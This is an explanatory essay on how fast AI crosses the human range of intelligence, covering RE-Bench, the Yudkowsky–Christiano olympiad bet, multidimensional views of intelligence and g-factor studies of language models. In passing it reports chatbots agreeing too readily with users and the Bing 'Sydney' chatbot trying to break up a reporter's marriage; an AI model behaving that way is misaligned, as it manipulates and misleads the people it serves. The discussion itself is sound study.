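RE-Bench, a test that METR published in November 2024, shows how hard it is to give a single date for when AI passed humans, even in a simplified kind of research. AI agents and human experts worked on the same open-ended machine-learning problems, such as making a piece of training code run faster. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with thirty-two they scored twice as high as the agents. Models have improved a lot since then, so the scores are out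 of date, but any date for AI passing humans at research still has to specify how long the project is and how skilled the humans are.

Measuring how long AI took to cross the human range also requires deciding how to count work that a person and an AI did together. If a person picks the question and an AI does all the programming, the result doesn't show how either would rank among researchers working alone. Claiming that an AI has reached Einstein's level means claiming that it can both choose the question and answer it.

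### Yudkowsky's 2025 concession

In 2025 an X user wrote that the biggest lesson of recent years was that the chart showing a tiny gap between village idiot and Einstein was completely wrong. Yudkowsky replied that he had underestimated this distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". In his defence, he said that the crossing had taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that arguably AI had only reached the village idiot's level with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. He added that he had won one of the few clear bets his peers had made against him on this subject.

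Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, was interested to see the reply. He had long thought the village idiot claim was the most obvious case where Yudkowsky and his colleagues had been "super wrong" about how AI would go, and he thought they had failed to admit it publicly. Another participant understood the 2008 essay to say that we can learn little from the differences we see among people and animals about how large differences could be in principle, and he asked what recent evidence had changed that. Shlegeris then partly withdrew his criticism, saying he had been sloppy and had taken Yudkowsky to be talking about how long or how expensive it would be to get from one level to another. He agreed with the point in the essay.

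Yudkowsky told Shlegeris that he had understood correctly and had no need to withdraw anything. Yudkowsky had meant that he was wrong about how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. He thought neither of them had been discussing how vast the space above Einstein is.

The 2008 essay makes no forecast about speed, but Yudkowsky did believe that AI would cross the human range quickly, and he now says he was mistaken. In his debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he predicted that AI would at some point make a fast local jump in ability, by which he meant one taking weeks or hours rather than years or decades. One participant, who had worked at Yudkowsky's institute, remembered people there expecting a few days, weeks or months between AI that could do almost no intellectual work and AI that could overpower humanity.

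If 93% of the 75 years went on getting to the village idiot, the remaining 7% is five and a quarter years. That is far longer than weeks, but it is a small enough share of the total to roughly match the image, which puts the two human labels close together on a long line. Another participant made a similar defence, saying that even if the step from village idiot to beyond Einstein took ten more years and another slump in AI funding, he would consider that close to a vertical curve.

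The percentage understates how long the crossing takes, because it wasn't over in 2025. If it began in 2020 and AI reaches Einstein's level in 2030, it will have taken ten years out of eighty, or 12.5%. Calendar years also understate the work involved, since companies spent far more on AI between 2020 and 2025 than anyone had in the previous seventy years. Most of the money and computing power would therefore have gone into crossing the human range.

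A better defence of part of the old forecast is that the jump Yudkowsky described to Hanson was supposed to come from AI improving AI, whereas human researchers did most of the work behind the crossings in the tables. The pace of those crossings counts against the speed claim when it relies only on the spacing of the labels, but much less against Urban's version, in which a machine at the village idiot's level redesigns itself.

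### The olympiad bet

The bet that Yudkowsky mentioned was with Paul Christiano, who had objected to the chimp precedent. They had argued in November 2021 about when AI would win a gold medal at the IMO, and Christiano set out the terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave a less than 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance of an AI solving the hardest problem, usually the sixth.

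The stake was one bit of "epistemic credit", which measures how much better one person's forecast was than the other's. To find it, take the ratio of the probabilities that the two gave to what happened, and then the base-2 logarithm:

- if an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16 ÷ 8) = 1 bit;
- if none did, Christiano would gain log₂(92 ÷ 84) ≈ 0.13, or about an eighth of a bit.

Someone who had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally could take one bit of evidence as a reason to give Yudkowsky twice as much weight. Christiano thought that would be too strong an update because neither of them had studied the question carefully.

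Before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained how he would judge the result in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. A problem counted only if the solution was fully correct. The system had four and a half hours for each day's problems, and its developers had to choose the system before seeing the problems. They could not run a hundred attempts and report the best. After the models from Google and OpenAI each solved five problems, the market resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation, according to a comment under his original post.

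Yudkowsky therefore won, but the bet was about when AI would reach one high level, not how long it would take to get there from a low one like the village idiot's. Both men also thought a gold medal unlikely, so his win means that he gave it better odds than Christiano did. Christiano had said in advance that the bet would mostly test an intuition about a field he had never worked in, and that it would bear little on deep facts about intelligence or on whether progress is continuous. Still, he expected a gold to raise his probability of a hard takeoff, an abrupt rise to superintelligence, perhaps from 30% to 50%.

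His reasoning was half right. He had worried that an older kind of theorem-proving program might get lucky in an easy year, but it was language models that won the gold, in a year with five fairly easy problems. He had also thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve a hard combinatorics problem that called for an original idea. The only problem the models failed to solve was the sixth, a hard combinatorics problem that was also the hardest under his rule.

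### Why the crossing has taken years

The simplest explanation is that the human range is wide. One participant in the 2025 exchange took this view and added that the similarity of human brains had never been good evidence that the range is narrow. Others wanted to keep the claim that it is narrow, so they looked for something about present-day AI that would make it slow to cross.

A language model learns by predicting what people have written, so training quickly brings it to roughly the level of the writers. To improve it further, developers have to find better material. The internet is full of text by people of ordinary ability, but there is no large collection of text that would teach a model to think like Einstein. On this account, progress slows at human level because of the data, regardless of how far apart dull and clever people are.

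If that were right, progress should slow down at about the human level. A critic in the same discussion objected that it hasn't, since METR's horizons, the lengths of task that models can handle, had kept rising smoothly after GPT-4, if anything a little faster than before. The defender replied that he meant instead that a single training run takes a model from random noise to roughly human ability in months, while each advance beyond that requires new research by people. The critic answered that performance rises roughly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training, both below and above the human level.

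These two descriptions can both be true. Suppose that every tenfold increase in computation raises a model by one step, and that a training run lasts 100 days. The model is two steps below its final level after one day and one step below it after ten. The remaining ninety days add only the last step, and another step would require a 1,000-day run on the same machines. Someone watching the run would see the model improve quickly and then slowly. The same would happen if the final level were that of a mouse, so the slowdown isn't evidence of a barrier at the human level.

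METR's scale has no point marked "human level", so it is a weak test of whether progress slows there. Chess does. Ratings from AI Impacts and the post on chess scalings imply that the best program gained about 31 points a year from 1957 to 1984, 58 a year from 1984 to 2006, when it passed Kasparov's rating, and 47 a year from 2006 to 2020. The earliest rating is doubtful, but programs seem to have passed through the top of the human range at about the speed at which they approached it. They also didn't learn chess by imitating human writing, so the explanation from text can't account for chess being the slowest crossing in the record.

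Another participant suggested that a model can make up for mediocre intelligence with an enormous amount of knowledge, including knowledge of how to solve problems. On this view, models move slowly through the range of human performance because their performance improves slowly as their knowledge grows. A tiny change to a brain could still make the difference between a dull person and a genius.

One example from Epoch AI's account of the 2025 olympiad is the first problem, which asks about lines covering a triangle of points. A person can see, and say in one sentence, that one line must run along a side and that removing it leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. The models reached the same conclusion through paragraphs of algebra. Epoch AI suspects that they had no spatial intuition and needed more thinking time to work around the lack of it.

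One way to test the idea is to count how many examples a learner needs. A person improves far more from a thousand games of chess or Go than a program does, which suggests that people have a capacity for learning that programs make up for with more games. A sceptic replied that developers have hardly tried to make programs learn from few games, since a program can easily generate more by playing against itself. He also estimated that networks for games are about a hundred times smaller than language models, which are in turn ten to a hundred times smaller than a human brain, and larger networks need less data. The comparison is therefore biased against machines, but the gap remains unexplained until someone builds a large network to learn from few games.

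A deeper objection is that intelligence may largely consist of knowing how to solve problems, a possibility the proponent himself raised. Herrmann and colleagues found that children differ from chimps mainly in how well they learn from others, and it would be odd to call what children learn this way a substitute for intelligence. If intelligence can't be separated from learned knowledge, there is no hidden scale on which humans span a narrow range while their results vary widely.

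**Jaggedness**, an uneven ability profile like the one Alexander described in self-driving cars, can make a general crossing slow even when each separate crossing is fast. If AI takes one year to cross the human range on each of ten tasks, and the crossings start a year apart, all ten take a decade. During that decade the system is neither clearly below people nor clearly above them, and its average lies in the human range.

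This fits language models well. It would explain how they went from the bottom to the top of competitive programming in two and a half years while people still argue about whether they match a competent researcher. It explains the games poorly, because chess and draughts are single tasks. Alexander applied it within chess as well, but any task can be divided until AI crosses the human range quickly on each piece, and then the claim that AI crosses the range quickly is no longer informative about the tasks people care about.

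The last defence of the chart is that AI hasn't started to cross the human range. If language models work differently from human minds, their results only look like a person's, and their progress tells us little about how fast a true AGI would go from dull to brilliant. One participant said he still expected roughly the original chart once such an AI arrived. Another challenged people to explain why they thought current models were at the village idiot's level at all.

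There was some evidence for this position in 2025. Someone in the discussion asked whether AI was yet as good as the worst professionals at doing a whole job without help. He thought that in many professions it wasn't, even where it was better at most of the separate tasks, though he made exceptions for therapy and tutoring. If a machine can't replace the least able person in a job, it hasn't begun to cross the human range for that job.

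Yudkowsky can't easily use this defence, because he placed GPT-4o or o1 at the village idiot's level. If no system so far counts, then AlphaGo's rapid rise and the olympiad gold don't count either, and the only support left for the speed claim is the argument from similar brains. Anyone who takes this view should say beforehand what would show that an AI has reached the bottom of the line. One possible test is doing the whole job of the weakest professional, unaided, for a year. Without a test, they could dismiss any slow crossing afterwards by saying it was made by the wrong kind of machine.

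## Many abilities and a single ranking

Anyone who asks when AI reached the bottom of the human range assumes that an AI has one overall level of intelligence. Many critics of the ladder image reject that assumption, arguing that intelligence is a collection of abilities and that a mind can be strong in some and weak in others, so it has no single place on a line. If they are right, the order claim fails, and the narrowness and speed claims need rewording because both refer to positions in that order.

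### Kelly's objection

The writer Kevin Kelly made this objection to Bostrom's diagram in *The AI Cargo Cult*, a 2017 essay for WIRED. He wrote that the diagram treats intelligence like loudness, with a small animal at the quiet end and a genius at the loud end, which makes it easy to imagine a machine louder than any genius. Kelly preferred to compare minds to symphonies, which vary in pitch, melody and tempo as well as loudness. He concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

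One of Kelly's examples is a squirrel, which can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns. A calculator is better at arithmetic than any person. Kelly also names eight animals, among them a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, and says we have no scientific evidence for putting them in order. The primate experiments that Deaner and colleagues combined do support a rough order, but they cover only one animal on Kelly's list, the gorilla.

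Kelly predicts that machines will surpass people in many abilities but that "no one entity will do all we do better". The second prediction doesn't follow from there being many abilities. By his own account, squirrels are better than people at one of them, so it makes sense to compare a single ability. A machine that was better than people at every ability would be smarter than humans in a clear sense.

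He has other reasons for doubting that anyone will build such a machine. Engineers face trade-offs, so a general-purpose machine can't match specialised ones at their own jobs. And after two centuries of industry, machines as a group can outrun and outlift any person, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

Trade-offs limit what a designer can do with fixed resources. A designer with 18 points to divide among three abilities can give each one 6, and can then raise one only by lowering another. With 27 points, each ability can get 9. A specialist with all 27 points in one ability would beat that machine at that ability, but the machine would still beat a person with 6 in each, and a superintelligence only has to beat people. The comparison with physical machines is better evidence, because it shows that progress doesn't automatically produce one machine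 that is better at everything. Still, manufacturers had little reason to combine a crane with a sewing machine, whereas some AI companies are trying to build general systems.

### No agreed weights

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel give a fuller version of the objection in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They reject the "linear model", in which every intelligent being has at least an approximate place on one scale. Even a forecast of exponential growth in intelligence depends on this model, because a graph of the growth needs a single quantity on its vertical axis. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also criticise the model's main landmark, the human level, as shifting, vague and centred on humans.

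The standard shifts because people think less of a task once a machine can do it. People considered chess mastery a peak of human intellect until computers achieved it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote a remark attributed to the computer scientist John McCarthy: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore."

To make the standard precise, someone would have to divide thinking into types of task, decide how much each matters, test a system on all of them and combine the results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a procedure, Model X, that gives a system an intelligence of 3.56. They argue there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible but gives a very different number.

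A dispute from early 2026 shows how much a ranking depends on the weight given to each ability. According to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), the philosophers Eddy Chen and David Danks and two colleagues argued that language models have already reached the human level. A critic in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* examines a similar argument, which compares language models to the Oracle of Delphi. The oracle answered only when asked, and according to the argument, a system can likewise be intelligent without ever setting its own goals. The critic thought this did not address the worry that general intelligence requires agency. Two people could agree about everything a model can do and still disagree about its level if one gives no weight to acting independently and the other considers it essential.

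Chilson and Schwitzgebel also ask why humans should be the standard, and not, for example, apes, which presumably have general intelligence even though they are bad at spelling. People can't sense electrical fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. A language model on a server in the desert with no power would achieve nothing, but a person in the deep sea would soon fail too. Blaming the model for failing in the desert, they suggest, would be like a dolphin blaming us for our poor skills in its environment.

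The philosopher Daniel Dennett had made a similar complaint about Chalmers's work on superintelligence. He said any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it is supposed to measure. In *The Singularity*, a reply to commentators, Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something people care about. That is a good answer for someone who wants to know which human jobs a machine could do, but it doesn't settle how to weight different abilities, since people care about different things.

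### Dominance

In the example below, each system has an ability profile of three scores, and the last three columns combine those scores in different ways.

| System | Ability profile | Sum with equal weights | Sum with third ability tripled | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6, 6 | 18 | 30 | 216 |
| B | 10, 9, 2 | 21 | 25 | 180 |
| C | 10, 9, 7 | 26 | 40 | 630 |

With equal weights, B leads A by 21 to 18. If the third ability counts three times as much as each of the others, A leads by 30 to 25. They tie when it counts 1.75 times as much, and we can't determine from the scores whether the right weight is higher or lower.

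Even with equal weights, the ranking depends on the units. If testers measured the third ability in units a third as large, A's 6 would become 18 and B's 2 would become 6. Addition would then put A ahead by 30 to 25, although neither system had changed. Multiplying the scores also puts A ahead. Multiplication suits work in which weakness at one stage spoils the rest, as in Shockley's account of publishing a paper.

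C is better than A at each ability, by 4, 3 and 1 points, so it beats A in every column and would stay ahead under any positive weights. **Dominance** means that one system is at least as good as another on every ability and better on at least one. C dominates A, and it also dominates B, which it equals on two abilities and beats on the third. Neither A nor B dominates the other. In such a case, giving enough weight to an ability at which one system leads will put that system ahead. A lead that survives every choice of positive weights therefore requires dominance.

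Ranking systems by dominance produces a **partial order**, which may rank only some pairs. C is above A and B, but A and B aren't ranked against each other. A ladder needs a total order, in which any two minds are either level or one above the other. Dominance needs only an ordinal scale for each ability, so changing the units can't reverse it. But an ordinal scale gives order without distance, so dominance doesn't show how far C is above A, and the narrowness claim depends on distances.

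Strict dominance is rare among real minds. Chimps beat two-year-old children at using a stick to reach something, and macaques beat the great apes in one learning test. Even Einstein might not dominate the village idiot, who could be better at remembering faces or calming a frightened horse. Dominance also becomes less likely as the list of abilities grows. If two minds are equally likely to lead on each of *n* unrelated abilities, the chance that one dominates the other is 1 ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is one in four for three abilities and one in 512 for ten. The chance is higher when abilities are correlated or when developers try to improve a system at everything.

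Most people would still call a human more intelligent than a squirrel, because they give little weight to the squirrel's better memory for acorns. Kelly's word "meaningless" is therefore too strong. Comparisons of overall intelligence are vague, but some, including this one, are clear enough that no plausible weighting of abilities would reverse them.

### Savant systems and strange intelligence

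Compared with A, system B is like the savant systems that Susan Schneider describes. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, Schneider (2024) calls both savant systems and superintelligence "hyperintelligent", and she thinks hyperintelligent AI already exists because today's chatbots are savants. They can write a ten-page paper in seconds, but they invent answers, agree too readily with users and reproduce biases from their training data. Some have behaved erratically. In February 2023, a Bing chatbot that Microsoft was testing took on an alter ego called Sydney and tried to break up a reporter's marriage.

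Schneider uses the savants to argue against expecting a humanlike stage before superintelligence. She defines "strict AGI" as AI whose behaviour on cognitive tasks matches a normal human's. A chatbot that overcame all its deficits wouldn't qualify, because it would still write papers in seconds, and its designers would have no reason to slow it down to fit the definition. In the example, an AI could go from (5, 3, 0) to (10, 9, 2) and then to (10, 9, 7) without ever coming close to (6, 6, 6). Bostrom's train would then reach superintelligence without passing through Humanville station. Schneider warns that people waiting for strict AGI may overlook important systems that already exist.

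Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept this and also argue that intelligence, unlike a mountain, has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark. They are responding to the objection that every AI must pass the human total at some point, even if its profile is never humanlike, just as every climber passes the three-quarter mark on the way to a summit. The example supports them, since (10, 9, 2) exceeds A's total with equal weights but falls below it when the third ability counts triple.

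They call the minds they expect "strange intelligence". In *Strange Intelligence, Strange Philosophy* (2023), Schwitzgebel had credited the idea to Chilson, then his doctoral student. A strange intelligence is far above people in some areas and below them in others, and even within one area it may combine unusual insight with mistakes that few people would make. The opposite is "familiar intelligence", which is similar to ours. A mind can be familiar outwardly, in how it behaves, or inwardly, in the mechanisms it uses. A dog's mind is more familiar than an octopus's, but both animals have to find food and a mate. AI has no such needs, and evolution didn't shape it.

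Image-recognition programs are an example of this strangeness. Researchers can make a program mislabel a photograph by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the programs don't understand what they classify. In a 2019 paper, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to image features that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite this finding and compare the errors to optical illusions, which people don't treat as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

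If minds can be ranked on a single line, a mind that can do a hard task should be able to do every easier one, so one silly mistake would be enough to place an AI well below us. If a mind can instead be strong in some abilities and weak in others, the mistake shows only one weakness. A high score is equally limited as evidence. Language models have scored above the human average on IQ tests, but these tests are useful for people because people's scores correlate with their other abilities, and that correlation may not hold in a machine.

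Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to keep some weaknesses relative to humans. They think hyperintelligence of Schneider's kind is much more likely than a system that outperforms people at virtually everything, because training data is limited and computers differ from brains. In February 2026 they gave everyday visual scenes and manual dexterity as examples of what AI still does badly. But a different design is a reason to expect a different profile of abilities, and that profile could still exceed ours on every ability. A system that scored (40, 9, 7) would be more uneven than B and would still dominate A.

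### Superintelligence without a single line

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers "virtually all domains of interest", so it is close to dominance and needs no total score. He also wrote in his book that the best AI of 2014 was "far below the human baseline on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability". This is also a claim that the ranking at the time didn't depend on how abilities were weighted.

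Bostrom describes a machine that reaches rough parity with the human baseline, later equals all of humanity combined, and eventually far exceeds it. But the machine and humans have different strengths, so the date of parity depends on how much weight each ability gets. The speed claim uses about that date as its starting point, and the definition of superintelligence doesn't specify it.

The words "virtually all" also leave room for argument. The imaginary superintelligence on the wheel of 20 domains beat people in only 17. If it scored 10 in those domains and 2 in the other three, and people scored 6 in all 20, people would have the higher weighted average if each of the three exceptions counted more than about 5.7 times as much as each of the other domains. The machine would score higher under most choices of weights, but someone who thought the exceptions included moral judgment might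 reject those weights.

Counting domains is no more neutral. A machine might be better than people at mathematics and worse at looking after children. It then leads in one domain out of two, but if we split mathematics into 19 branches, it leads in 19 out of 20.

Bostrom's phrase "of interest" at least limits the list. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many goals in many environments, and they point out that no finite system could succeed at every goal everywhere. No machine could outperform people at every goal in every environment, since someone can always describe a situation in which the machine fails and a person succeeds. A useful comparison needs a shorter list, and whoever makes it has to defend what it includes.

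### The argument from size

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), a parody dated 1 April, appeared a few weeks before Kelly's essay. It offers seven arguments that machines can never be larger than people. One mirrors the objection that intelligence has many dimensions by attacking the idea of "human-level largeness". Size can mean height, weight or volume, so on this reasoning nobody can say what it would mean for a machine to be as large as a human.

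The joke works because some machines are plainly larger than people. A lorry is taller, wider, longer and heavier than its driver, so it is larger even though size has several dimensions. Only some pairs have no clear answer, such as a person and a lamp post, which is taller but thinner.

That refutes the claim that "smarter than humans" must be meaningless. But the parody can't show whether future AI will be more like the lorry or the lamp post. Size is also unusually easy to compare, since it has few dimensions and everyone agrees how to measure them. Intelligence may have hundreds, with no agreed list and no standard units for most of them.

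### Chalmers's particular capacities

Another way round the problem is to stop talking about intelligence. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, first argues for an intelligence explosion on the assumption that intelligence is a single measurable quantity, and then restates the argument without it. The new version uses two particular capacities, G and H. G might be the ability to write programs, and H might be some kind of reasoning that we care about. He makes these assumptions:

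- people can create systems with more G than they have themselves;
- an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G;
- a large enough increase in G will produce an increase in H.

If the first system has δ times as much G as its makers, where δ is greater than 1, the next can have at least δ times as much as the first. After *n* generations, G has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ. At a gain of 10% per generation, G increases a hundredfold in 49 generations, and if it doubles each time, it does so in seven. H rises along with G unless something intervenes, such as a disaster or a decision to stop.

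This argument doesn't require anyone to rank whole minds, because it can hold even if the system with enormous programming ability remains worse than a child at something else. It therefore gives Urban's version of the speed claim, which is based on self-improvement, a form that withstands the objection that intelligence has many dimensions.

After hearing Chalmers speak in 2009, an audience member complained in Rationally Speaking (2009) that G was an unspecified quantity, connected to an unspecified set of capacities by an unspecified mathematical function. The published paper is more specific, giving programming ability as an example of G, but its argument still needs a scale on which "proportionate" makes sense, and programming ability has no obvious natural unit. Chalmers admits that his original argument has the same problem. If it succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost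 certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one.

The assumption of proportionate gains could also be false. Chalmers describes a case in which a gain of 10% leads to a gain of 5% in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after. If the gains kept halving, the total improvement would never exceed about 21%.

The argument also doesn't show which abilities would rise with G, which Chalmers calls a substantive open question. He finds it more plausible that better design ability would improve the ability to do science than the ability to be happy. He adds that the connection can be indirect, because G only has to increase the ability to create systems that have H. A program that was bad at negotiation might still write another program that was good at it. That makes uneven ability less of an obstacle, but someone still has to show that the first program could write the better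 one.

### The 2025 dispute over the graphs

In a May 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, Expertium (2025) argued that people should stop drawing ladder images that include AI because AI was developing in a deeply inhuman way. He used Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro as an example of jaggedness, or uneven ability. When asked for a text of exactly 269 words, the model wrote 401. It needed hundreds of hours and a lot of help to finish a Pokémon video game that children play. Yet it could write code and use dozens of languages, and Expertium thought it would probably beat him at guessing where a photograph was taken. He couldn't imagine an upbringing that would produce a person with those abilities and weaknesses.

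Some replies questioned whether the failures were fair tests. Roger Dearnaley pointed out that a language model produces tokens, which are pieces of text that don't always match whole words. He compared the task to asking a person to talk until they had said 269 words beginning with T. Another reader, bhauth, objected that "AI" isn't one fixed system. ChatGPT couldn't reliably work out the result of a JavaScript program unless someone let it run the program. Similarly, B could dominate A if it had a specialised tool that scored 7 on the third ability and knew when to use it.

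A reader called sam b tried the word-counting task on o3, an OpenAI model released in April 2025, and it succeeded. Expertium replied that he had never thought the task especially hard, and that his point was the sharp contrast between what a model could and couldn't do, even on closely related tasks. Richard Kennaway then asked how long it would be before AI was out of sight above human experts at one thing and "merely far above them" at another. Expertium replied that, on current trends, AI would soon be superhuman at some branches of mathematics but only moderately good at ordering pizza, which was why he thought a single scale works badly for comparing AI with people.

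Steven Byrnes, who brought up the parody about supersized machines, thought people could still learn something useful from the graphs, although they can also misread them. sam b gave the most substantial defence. He accepted that one line is a poor guide to the uneven abilities of current models, but he expected AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years, and he thought a single line would describe that change reasonably well. Expertium said one dimension would still be the wrong way to show it, even if AI surpassed people broadly in a short time.

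Dominance helps to explain why sam b's defence can work. Suppose an AI improves as follows, while a person stays at (6, 6, 6):

| Year | AI's profile | Sum with equal weights (person: 18) | Sum with third ability tripled (person: 30) | Which dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 3, 0 | 8 | 8 | person |
| 2 | 10, 9, 2 | 21 | 25 | neither |
| 3 | 10, 9, 5 | 24 | 34 | neither |
| 4 | 10, 9, 7 | 26 | 40 | AI |

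The AI is ahead by year 2 with equal weights, but only by year 3 if the third ability counts triple. With any positive weights, it is behind in year 0 and ahead in year 4. So however much people disagree about which abilities matter, they can differ by at most four years about when the AI overtook the person. If the same changes took forty years, they could differ by decades.

The word "almost" weakens this guarantee. Calculators beat people at arithmetic long before language models existed, so someone who cared only about arithmetic would say that machines overtook us in the last century. Someone who gave enough weight to caring for a sick child would still rank us above an AI that was better at everything else. The five-year limit holds only for people with less extreme weights, and sam b's five years was itself a forecast.

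His defence also doesn't help much during the passage. In year 2 the AI is far better than the person at two abilities and far worse at the third. An employer who saw only its 21 to 18 lead might give it a job that depended on the third ability.

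## General intelligence as a single quantity

The weights in that comparison were arbitrary, and the scores of one person and one machine can't show which weights are right. Psychologists derive weights from the results of many people on many tests, and they call the resulting quantity the g factor, where g stands for general intelligence. If g were a single thing that every mind has in some amount, the ladder could measure it.

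### How psychologists find g

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests are as varied as vocabulary, arithmetic, pattern puzzles and memory for digits. The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported positive correlations between tests in 1904, and later researchers found the same in many cultures. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between people's scores on a wide range of tests at 0.45 to 0.50.

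The researcher then looks for a single hidden score for each person, g, that would reproduce these correlations as closely as possible. A test's loading is its correlation with g. If g alone connected two tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6, their scores would correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance, or spread in scores, that g accounts for. The usual summary figure is the average of these shares over all the tests. If every pair of tests correlated at 0.5, every loading would be √0.5, or about 0.71, and g would account for 50% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac give 40 to 50% as typical for people.

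A simpler method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from person to person. It tends to give higher percentages. When *k* tests all correlate with each other at *r*, the first component's share of the variance is

(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *k*

At a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 55% for ten tests and 60% for five. Even five unrelated tests give 20%. So a percentage means little unless we know the method and the number of tests.

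Among people, g is a useful summary. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that g factors from independently built test batteries correlate at more than 0.95, and that g predicts education, job performance and health. But g leaves about half the variance in test scores unexplained. On a test with a g loading of 0.71, a person one standard deviation above average in g has about one chance in six of scoring below average.

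### Correlations without a common cause

The g factor describes differences among people. If everyone had the same scores, there would be no correlations and no g, though everyone could think as well as before. Krakauer therefore separates psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes it. Some psychologists have equated that capacity with the speed of mental processing or with a particular brain network. Others have shown that the same pattern can arise without it.

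In 1916, Godfrey Thomson proposed a sampling model in which the mind contains many small, independent processes and each test draws on some of them. If there are 1,000 processes and each test uses 500 at random, two tests will share about 250, or half of what each one uses. Their scores will then correlate at about 0.5, which is close to the average correlation between people's scores on different tests. The scores correlate even though none of the processes is general intelligence and having more of one doesn't mean having more of another.

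In the mutualism model, which Han van der Maas and colleagues published in 2006, abilities help each other to grow. A child with a larger vocabulary learns more from reading, and reading in turn improves the child's reasoning. A version with two abilities shows how this creates a correlation. Each ability ends up at its own limit, *L*, plus a fraction, *M*, of the other ability's final level:

*x*₁ = *L*₁ + *M* × *x*₂
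*x*₂ = *L*₂ + *M* × *x*₁

If the two limits are unrelated and vary equally from person to person, the final levels will correlate at 2*M* ÷ (1 + *M*²). With *M* at 0.25, the correlation is 0.47. In this case, g results from development, and a newborn wouldn't have it.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory (2016) also relies on shared processes, but the sharing isn't random. Most tests require people to control their attention and hold information in mind, in addition to skills specific to words, numbers or shapes. Someone who loses track halfway through a problem will get it wrong however good their vocabulary is. Weak attention therefore lowers scores on nearly every test, which makes the scores correlate.

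All these accounts predict positive correlations, so we can't use those correlations to decide which is right. But the accounts have different implications for the ladder. If g were mainly the speed of a brain's signals, a machine could have more of it than Einstein, and extending the ladder past him would make sense. If Thomson was right, a higher g means having more of the particular processes that human tests happen to sample, and a machine built from other processes might have no clear amount of g.

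### IQ tests for machines

In 2003, Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe gave a program of about 960 lines some standard IQ tests. The program, an undergraduate project, could continue number series such as 7, 10, 13, 16, and it used a list of 25,143 words to find endings that completed several words at once. On the kinds of question it couldn't attempt, Sanghi and Dowe gave it the score expected from guessing. The program could do nothing but answer test questions, yet it scored above the human average of 100 on some of the tests.

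The link between people's IQ scores and their other abilities depends on how they acquire the skills the tests measure. A person with a large vocabulary, for example, has usually worked out the meanings of many words from context, which takes reasoning, while a program can look them up.

The psychologist Douglas Detterman suggested a fairer test in 2011, after IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. As Ilić and Gignac describe it, experts on human intelligence would write a new set of IQ tests for computers. At the harder of two levels, programmers could not add data or algorithms to suit the tests. Even then, a high score wouldn't show that the machine was good at anything outside the tests. To find out whether it was, researchers would have to look for correlations among the scores of many machines.

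### The common factor in language models

Several groups have done this with AI, treating each model as a person and each benchmark, a standard set of tasks, as a mental test. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 language models from a public website and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They scored the models on 12 tests covering reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73, well above the human figure. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance.

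The researchers had expected to find four narrower abilities below the general one, as psychologists find narrower abilities in people, but that model didn't fit the data. They found only one, which combined knowledge and reading.

The correlations were high partly because the tests were unusually reliable. Half of them had 300 or more questions, and a model doesn't get tired. The tests were also alike, since all of them used text and nine of the twelve came from the same collection of exam questions, MMLU. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that seeing where objects are, grasping them and responding to people's emotions also require intelligence, and none of the tests covered these.

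Other analyses have found a strong common factor. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that one component explained roughly 80% of the variance in benchmark scores across about 80 publicly available models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor in 156 models. Krakauer also found a single factor, using 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which uses only benchmarks created since 2023, gives a lower figure for the variance explained.

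| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by the leading factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | about 80 | several | about 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | created since 2023 | about half |

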